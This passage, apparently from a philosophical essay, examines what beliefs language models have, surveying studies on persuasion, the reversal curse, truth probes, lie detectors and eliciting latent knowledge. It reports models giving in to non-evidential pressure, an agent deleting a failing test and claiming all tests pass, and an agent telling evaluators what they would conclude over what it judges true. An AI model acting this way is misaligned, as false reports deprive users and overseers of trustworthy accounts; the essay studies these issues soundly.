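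These are reasonable choices for a test of coherence. But the experiment never compares two domains, so it can't be evidence that a language model has only one correct domain.

### Branching a conversation

The sixteen answers come from the same network but not from a single train of thought. To find out how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case before asking them for a probability. They collected five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then continued each piece five times, each time asking for a probability.

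Typically, about half of the variation in answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning they continued. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked all sixteen questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another about the same case, but they generally predicted other answers that followed the same reasoning better, sometimes much better.

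This bears on whether the believer is the network or the conversation. The two conversations about Lu differed because the users supplied different information. But these start from identical text and diverge only because the network generates its reasoning partly at random. An ascriber who wants to predict the next answer should therefore consider the reasoning so far. The experiment covered only two models, and neither was the strongest in the study.

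### Beliefs under pressure

A user can also change a model's answers substantially without giving it evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to persuade models to abandon five propositions: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They chose these as candidates for core beliefs, on which many other beliefs depend. We would expect someone to keep a core belief even when she can't answer an argument against it.

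Each conversation began with a false claim about the Earth, Spain or arithmetic, such as that the Earth is flat. After the model rejected the claim, the experimenters applied four kinds of pressure, none of which was evidence for it. They argued that the model was only repeating its training data and couldn't know anything, appealed to friendship and trust, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised how it argued. They ran five fresh conversations for each model and proposition, and counted a capitulation if the model endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement in at least one of them.

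All eight models from October 2025 gave in to appeals to trust, typically within three to eight turns. GPT-4o, for example, declared the Earth flat and described ships that recede without dipping below the horizon. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals, but the experimenters eventually found a way to make every model give in. The newer models tended to concede that their confidence only reflected their training data, then accept that this left them no grounds for rejecting any particular claim, and finally withdraw the proposition.

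Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five propositions were not core beliefs of these models under the conditions tested. Their best evidence is that when the models gave in, none kept the proposition while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. But the study counts a model that gave in once in five conversations the same as one that gave in all five times, so the results don't show how often the models gave in. Sokol and colleagues also didn't test people or less central propositions. If a model gave up a shop's opening hours after one turn and 2 + 2 = 4 only after twelve, it would still be more resistant to giving up the arithmetic.

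A model can capitulate without having lost a belief or having lacked one from the start. Marti's link between accepting a sentence and believing what it expresses holds only for sincere speakers, and one of the prompts instructs the model to state the false claim "as our shared ground". People often go along with something for the sake of a conversation. Sokol and colleagues discouraged hypothetical agreement and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model might go along with a user without saying so. Suspending judgement is also ambiguous, since a philosophy student may agree in a seminar that she can't be certain there is a road outside and still look both ways before crossing it.

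We could learn more by giving the model a task. Suppose it has just agreed that the Earth is flat, and we ask it to plan the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. On a flat map centred on the North Pole, the straight line between them is more than twice as long as the real route. If the model plans the real route, the conversation has changed what it says about the Earth's shape but not how it plans. If it uses the flat map, the conversation has changed something that guides its actions, even if the same network treats the Earth as round in the next conversation. We would have reason to say that it had no belief about the matter only if its answers and plans followed no pattern in either conversation. Smolin and Wilder's method could serve the same purpose, by checking whether one number still predicts a model's decisions after it gives in.

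It would also help to know whether the models soon returned to their original answers, which would suggest that they had agreed without changing their beliefs. Sokol and colleagues are unclear about this. They say in their methods section that they stopped each conversation at the first capitulation, but in a figure caption they describe conversations that always continue for twenty turns.

The arithmetic case is harder to describe with possible worlds. A model that comes to believe that Barcelona is the capital of Spain exchanges one set of worlds for another. But 2 + 2 = 4 is true in every possible world, so no belief set can leave it open, and a model that believed it false would, like Hobbes, have an empty belief set. Someone who uses only possible worlds must therefore say that the model is unsure what the sentence means or is merely going along with the user, rather than that it is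 undecided about arithmetic. The transcripts alone don't support this over the simpler description that the model stopped accepting that 2 + 2 = 4.

### Facts that models recall in one direction

Language models have also conflicted with the subset rule over much simpler sentences. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". If the film has exactly one director, this is true at the same worlds as "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington". A possible-worlds model gives both sentences the same content, so an agent who believes one must also believe the other.

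GPT-3 did well only when a question followed the order of the training sentences:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

When the name had come first in training and the question gave only the description, the model was no more likely to answer with the correct name than with a random one. Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. It could draw the inference when the fact was in the prompt, but it could not reliably recall a fact in the reverse of the direction in which it had learned it.

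*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the asymmetry partly to training on text from left to right. Training on "A is B" directly rewards a model for predicting B after A, but not for predicting A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a model trained on facts in only one direction doesn't learn to answer in the other.

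Other training methods can reduce the problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of the training sentences and trained models to fill them in. On the invented celebrities, one such method raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 86.4%, and another to 45.0%. When they never hid the name that came first in a sentence, accuracy fell back to zero. The models had apparently learned to answer in the reverse direction because they had been trained to do so, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign inside the models of a single record used for both directions.

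The effect persists in more recent models, but it looks much milder. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from about nine percentage points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the invented celebrities, because a model's training data may state a real fact in both directions.

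The multiple-choice result resembles Elga and Rayo's "dreamt" example, and Stalnaker could explain both with several belief sets. Whoever ascribes the beliefs then has to say which questions go with which belief set, and evidence about training and recall is a better guide to that than logic.

Calderon's study also shows how much the beliefs ascribed to a model can depend on the ascriber's rule. The study counts a fact as encoded if a model usually reproduces it in at least one of two tasks that supply the original context. It counts the fact as known only if the model usually answers all four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. Without reasoning first, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Someone who ascribes a belief after one correct answer will therefore credit these models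 with far more beliefs than someone who requires every answer to be correct.

### Opacity in reports of attitudes

A language model also has to interpret what people say about one another's beliefs and desires. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether two older models, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, represent opacity. They used pairs of sentences such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". The two sentences can differ in truth value, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" must have the same truth value.

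Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart from the models' internal representations of the sentences. It was right every time, but it could have succeeded just by detecting verbs like "wants". So they joined the sentences, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the wording in only one half. The classifier then had to identify whether the change was in the "wants" half or the "speaks" half. Its accuracy fell to about chance, at 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large.

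Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on their own labels for the pairs, so it had a chance to learn the intended reading, though one might object to the labels themselves. A speaker can sometimes use her own description of someone when reporting what another person wants, as in the report about Pete and Ann's tennis lessons, and Wu and colleagues admit that untrained people would probably call the opaque pairs equivalent too. The result still suggests that these two models didn't represent the distinction in a form that a simple classifier could use, but it is weak evidence about current models, which are far larger. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) compares more recent models with people, but on a different ability, working out what an expression refers to from the meanings of its parts.

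Understanding opacity in other people's beliefs is also different from having opaque beliefs. To test for opaque beliefs, we need a case like the stargazer's, where a model has two ways of identifying one thing and fails to connect them. One of Berglund's examples comes close. GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it couldn't identify her son when asked about her by name.

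## Whether access to a system's internal states fixes what it believes

GPT-4's answers about Tom Cruise's mother don't show how the network stores the fact. Researchers with access to a network can read its weights (the values fixed by training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a particular text). They can also change any of these numbers, see what happens to the output, and start again from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a human speaker.

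Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think there is good reason to look for a language model's beliefs inside it, because behaviour tells us less about a model than about a person. This is partly because a model can't collect its winnings from a bet and might not want them. Smolin and Wilder have since learned a good deal from bets with stated pay-offs, so behavioural evidence is more useful than Herrmann and Levinstein suggest.

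Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, worries about mimicry. When a child passes a psychological test, we credit her with the ability partly because we know her brain resembles an adult's, but we have no such knowledge about language models. His example is Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to people who knew the answer. The example shows that it matters how a system produces its answers. But investigators exposed Hans by changing who questioned him, without examining his brain. Internal access would have to help us choose between interpretations that predict the same behaviour to settle anything that better behavioural tests cannot.

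### Logging a system's attitudes

Lewis imagined a radical interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person. No real interpreter knows that much, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we can come much closer with an AI system, because we can know nearly all the computational facts about it. He proposes to explain such systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. This requires knowing more than which concepts are active, because "kill" and "humans" may both be active whether the system is representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also requires knowing the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has starting a war as its goal.

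The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging. A second program would take the computational facts about a system, and any relevant facts about its environment, and list the system's attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log records that the system has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to f8, and adopts the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, but a log could be limited to judgements active at the time. Chalmers avoids disputes about minds by including generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, and allows their contents to be sets of possible worlds.

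A full list of weights and activations contains only numbers. To derive a content such as "I will win if I move my queen" from them, we need what Chalmers calls a psychosemantic theory, which says when a state has a particular content. He finds two main ideas in existing theories. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, as some neurons represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. The other is that a state's content depends on how the system uses it. For example, if amplifying an activation makes a network talk about cats, that is some evidence that the activation represents cats. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither idea alone yields a complete theory, and he grants that theories based on use often leave contents indeterminate.

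Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained classifiers to read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers change the activations for a black piece on square e4 to those for a white piece, the network makes moves that suit a white piece there. Chalmers thinks this is stronger evidence that the network represents the board than correlation alone would be.

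The content researchers assign to a system's activations can still depend on which examples they choose. If they had used only positions where it was Black's turn, "There is a black piece on e4" and "the player to move has a piece on e4" would be true in the same positions, and changing the activations would have the same effect on either reading. Positions where it is White's turn would distinguish the two readings, but someone would first have to think of the second one.

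In each of the methods that Chalmers assesses, the content comes partly from outside the system:

| Method | Source of the content | Chalmers's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A researcher chooses a proposition and labels cases as true or false | It can find only propositions that someone chose in advance |
| Sparse autoencoder | A person or another model looks for what activates each feature | It finds concepts more readily than whole propositions |
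| Chain of thought | We read the model's written reasoning as ordinary language | The writing may misdescribe the model's internal processes or leave much out |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Anthropic researchers trained one with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about 100 units were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made Claude keep bringing up the bridge. However, other bridges could also activate the unit.

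Unlike probes, this method can find features that nobody was looking for. If the tea taster from earlier were a network, an autoencoder might find a unit that was active for one cup and not for the other. We would learn that our domain was too coarse. So we can sometimes learn from internal access that a system draws a distinction we have missed, but we would still need to find out what the distinction is before we could write an informative entry in the log.

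### Whether the log depends on its interpreter

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 abstract for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, uses the old problem of indeterminacy to argue against thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes make equally good sense of a system's behaviour and internal organisation, there is no unique sequence of beliefs to log, and the entries depend on choices the interpreter has already made. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints of ideal rationality or behaviour strict enough to leave only one ascription.

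Knowing more about a system's computations doesn't by itself settle what it believes. If a network, like Ines, has seen salt dissolve only within some region, its weights and activations are the same whether we interpret its word "dissolves" in the ordinary way or the deviant way. We can use them to choose between these interpretations only if we have a theory that connects them to contents.

Chalmers could take the first option, since his project doesn't require interpretationism. The abstract's argument also depends on the inference that if the evidence doesn't determine the attitudes, there is nothing unique to recover. An interpretationist may accept that inference, but on other theories there could be a fact about what the system believes that we can't discover, and the log would be uncertain rather than relative to its interpreter. But these theories also have difficulties. Information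 can't distinguish two conditions that always occurred together in training, just as it couldn't distinguish the two things Ines might mean.

Strict rationality, the other option, fits language models badly. Under this constraint, a log would include the belief that Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son among GPT-4's beliefs, and we would wrongly expect the model to answer correctly the question it got wrong. If we relax the constraint to fit what GPT-4 does, we rule out fewer rival interpretations. Williams's requirement of good inference from the evidence involves the same trade-off when the system often reasons badly.

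A more modest reply is to log only what all the good interpretations share, as McCarthy recommended for machines. An engineer who wants to know whether a system is about to delete her files can ignore a disagreement about distant salt. This helps less when the interpretations differ over something important, such as whether a system wants to help its users or only wants their approval. But there is usually a fact about which goal the system has, even if we don't know it, because the two goals would sometimes lead to different actions. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat a log as the one correct record of a system's thoughts, but a much weaker reason not to use a partial log for prediction.

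### How a truth probe learns

Researchers who look for beliefs inside language models most often use probes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained theirs as follows:

1. They collected statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and labelled each one 1 if it was true and 0 if it was false.
2. They ran each statement through a model and recorded the activations at the final full stop. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model they concentrate on, this gives a list h of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers.
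3. At each layer, they subtracted the average over the training statements to get a centred list h̃.
4. They then looked for a list of weights w that gives high values to the statements labelled 1 and low values to the others, using the formula

p(y = 1 | h̃) = σ(w · h̃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If there were only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and h̃ = (1, 0.5), then w · h̃ would be 1.5 and the probe would give the statement a probability of about 0.82. Researchers call w a truth direction.

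The labels already contain an interpretation. The researchers read each statement in its ordinary sense and record whether it is true, which may differ from what the model believes. If the model places a city in the wrong country, a label that is correct about the city misstates the model's belief. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing facts that the model probably knows, but that is a form of charity, because they assume that the model mostly agrees with them and then look for an internal state that fits the assumption.

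Even a perfect probe would not show what the model takes a sentence to mean. Suppose a model used "prime" as Hal does, for numbers one less than a cube. The probe could correctly indicate that the model treats "26 is prime" as true, and we would still not know that its belief was about cubes. In Marti's terms, the probe would supply the set of sentences that the model accepts, which is the evidence his radical interpreter starts with. This would improve on conversation, because we would no longer have to assume that the speaker was sincere, but we would still have to work out what the sentences meant.

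Some researchers have tried to do without labels. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes how Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction by using the logical relation between statements and their negations. If p(s) is the probability that a probe gives to a statement s, consistency requires

p(s) + p(not s) = 1

But if p meets this requirement, so does 1 − p, which swaps truth and falsehood throughout. Any consistent person's opinions also meet it, however mistaken they are. So researchers have to check the direction against statements they already know to be true or false, or find another reason to think that it tracks what the model believes.

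### Criteria for a belief representation

Early probes had a more basic fault. In work that appeared in 2023 and 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann examined the probes of Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and found, as Poulis and colleagues report, that they failed on negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein then proposed four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like:

| Criterion | Question about the representation |
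|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does it mark true statements as true in areas where we would expect the model to know the answer? |
| Coherence | Does it treat logically related statements consistently? |
| Uniformity | Does it work in the same way for different subjects? |
| Use | Does the model rely on it when producing its output? |

A representation can meet these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein also want it to be useful to us, so a state we couldn't interpret or measure wouldn't qualify, even if it worked like a belief inside the model. That requirement makes sense for designing a measurement, but it excludes beliefs that depend on distinctions we don't draw. The criteria also concern how a model marks sentences as true or false, and they rule out many bad probes without settling what the sentences mean to the model.

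Poulis and colleagues have since explained much of the trouble with negation. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes almost always ranked true negated statements below false ones, as we would expect if these early layers encoded only whether the city and the country belong together. Probes trained in the same way on the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. The affirmative training data fitted two interpretations equally well, that a probe was tracking truth or that it was tracking whether the city and country belong together, and the negated statements distinguished them.

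It has proved harder to show that a model represents truth in the same way across tasks. In the same study, probes could read truth in earlier layers for simple facts than for arithmetic or for counting several cities, and they generalised much less well when the model had to work out intermediate results. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth directions. All four models were small, the largest having about nine billion parameters. These results fit a hypothesis from Ying and colleagues, described in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), that models have many truth directions, some general and others specific to a subject. A model with many truth directions could still have a single set of beliefs, since it might represent the same kind of verdict in different ways.

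Role play raises the question of whose beliefs a probe measures. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. That is a failure for a lie detector meant to flag falsehoods, but if the believer is the character rather than the network, a probe that followed the conspiracy theorist's opinions might be measuring beliefs correctly.

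*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to whether it is true. It also found a separate direction for falsehoods that people of a past era believed, almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This suggests that a model can represent what a character would endorse separately from what is true, but it doesn't show which of the two the model believes.

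Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. He had independent evidence of those beliefs from the models' written reasoning and their performance on other tasks. All four detectors had worked better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lie, but those that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. A detector that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5), partly because the beliefs were ones he could verify from such reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

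### Labelling deception

Testing a deception detector requires examples known to be deceptive or honest. But whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset with a typical rule for labeling lies. A reply counts as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model wrongly judged a statement that it otherwise gets right. The rule assumes that the model has the same belief in both conversations.

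In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give a reason to doubt this assumption. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, although strong evidence or jailbreak-like prompts could change its answer. They also gave it more fanciful roles, such as a secret agent guarding a bunker, but it almost always dropped these when told to stop role-playing. They suggest that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

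Gemini might just have been following instructions, but Smith and colleagues doubt it, because telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since a determined liar would also stick to her story. Training a model to believe something false doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers still have to check whether the model acquired the belief.

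Smith and colleagues accept a form of interpretationism and explain why it is hard to apply to language models. We can guess that an animal wants food or safety, but we are often unsure of both what a language model wants and what it believes. In a simple conversation, all its actions are utterances, so we can't compare what it says with what it does.

Smith and colleagues add that there may be no ground truth about exactly which proposition a system believes. Suppose someone arrives at work without her keycard and says that she left it at home. She might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, or she might believe something less definite. Smith and colleagues treat this as a limit on how precisely we can state a belief and don't conclude that beliefs are meaningless. The indeterminacy in their example is mild, since every candidate implies that the card is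 at home.

Smith and colleagues suggest studying more agentic systems, such as coding models, whose actions may conflict with what they say. For example, an agent might delete the only test that its program fails and then report that all the tests pass. The deletion is evidence that the agent knew about the failure, which we couldn't have inferred from the report. But the agent might have deleted the test because it thought the test was obsolete. To check, we would have to vary the situation, perhaps by giving it an obsolete test that passes and seeing whether it deletes that one too. Smith and colleagues warn that deception can be at least as hard to label outside artificial tests, because there are more possible explanations.

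### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if we could state exactly what a system believed, the system might not tell us. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem in 2021.

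One example is an artificial agent that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and is asked whether the sun was shining. Sunshine is a latent variable, meaning that it affects the measurements but the developers have no direct record of it. Friedl and colleagues represent this kind of situation with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables, including the agent's decisions and reward, with arrows from causes to effects. One diagram, M*, describes the real environment. Another, Mᴬ, is the agent's subjective model, and it gives the probabilities the agent assigns to sunshine after seeing the measurements.

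An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model, given its observations o:

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ, with probabilities from Mᴬ

A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can be honest without being truthful. An honest answer also needn't express a belief as the subset rule defines it. If a weather reporter gives sun a probability of 0.4, and rain and fog 0.3 each, its honest answer is "sun", even though it considers all three possible.

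Developers might hope to train an honest system by rewarding correct answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. But they also prove that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee honesty in new situations. Suppose a human engineer judges whether pieces of code work, and is right about every piece used in training. Two goals then earn the same rewards:

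- Say whether the code works.
- Say what the engineer would conclude.

The goals lead to different answers when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. An agent with the second goal will call the code correct, even if a fault is more probable according to its own model. This agent also gives the best possible answers in training, so a method that might produce any agent that performs optimally there might produce this one. The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, because every agent that performs optimally will copy them.

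The impossibility result depends on several assumptions, and weakening them has different effects:

| Assumption | If we weaken it |
|---|---|
| The training method is indifferent between agents that behave optimally in training | A method that favours honest agents, for example by inspecting their internal states, could avoid the result |
| The evaluator makes mistakes in some situation outside training | If the evaluator is right everywhere, the two goals always recommend the same answer |
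| The agent and the developers share a set of variables and a language for them | It may be unclear what an honest answer would be |

The theorem relies mainly on the indifference assumption, which is that training may produce any agent that does well enough. Given this assumption, we need only show that a dishonest agent can do well enough. The theorem gives no probability of getting such an agent, so it is compatible with a training method that nearly always produces honest ones. The result about predictable mistakes also requires, among other things, that the agent's answers affect only its reward.

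The impossibility result is about agents reporting their beliefs unreliably, not about beliefs whose content is unknown. Friedl and colleagues give the agent the same variables as the real environment and assume that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, so there is a definite fact about what the agent believes about the sun. They explicitly exclude cases where the agent conceives of the world differently from its developers.

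The two problems become linked if developers try to select honest agents by examining their internal states. They would have to identify the activations that represent the agent's opinion about the sun, and so would have to answer the question that the theorem sets aside. The agent's honesty would not answer it. Suppose a weather reporter has no variable for sunshine, only one for how much light reaches the ground, which can also be high under thin cloud. It may be willing to share its best guess about the light, but someone has to decide whether that guess counts as an answer about the sun.
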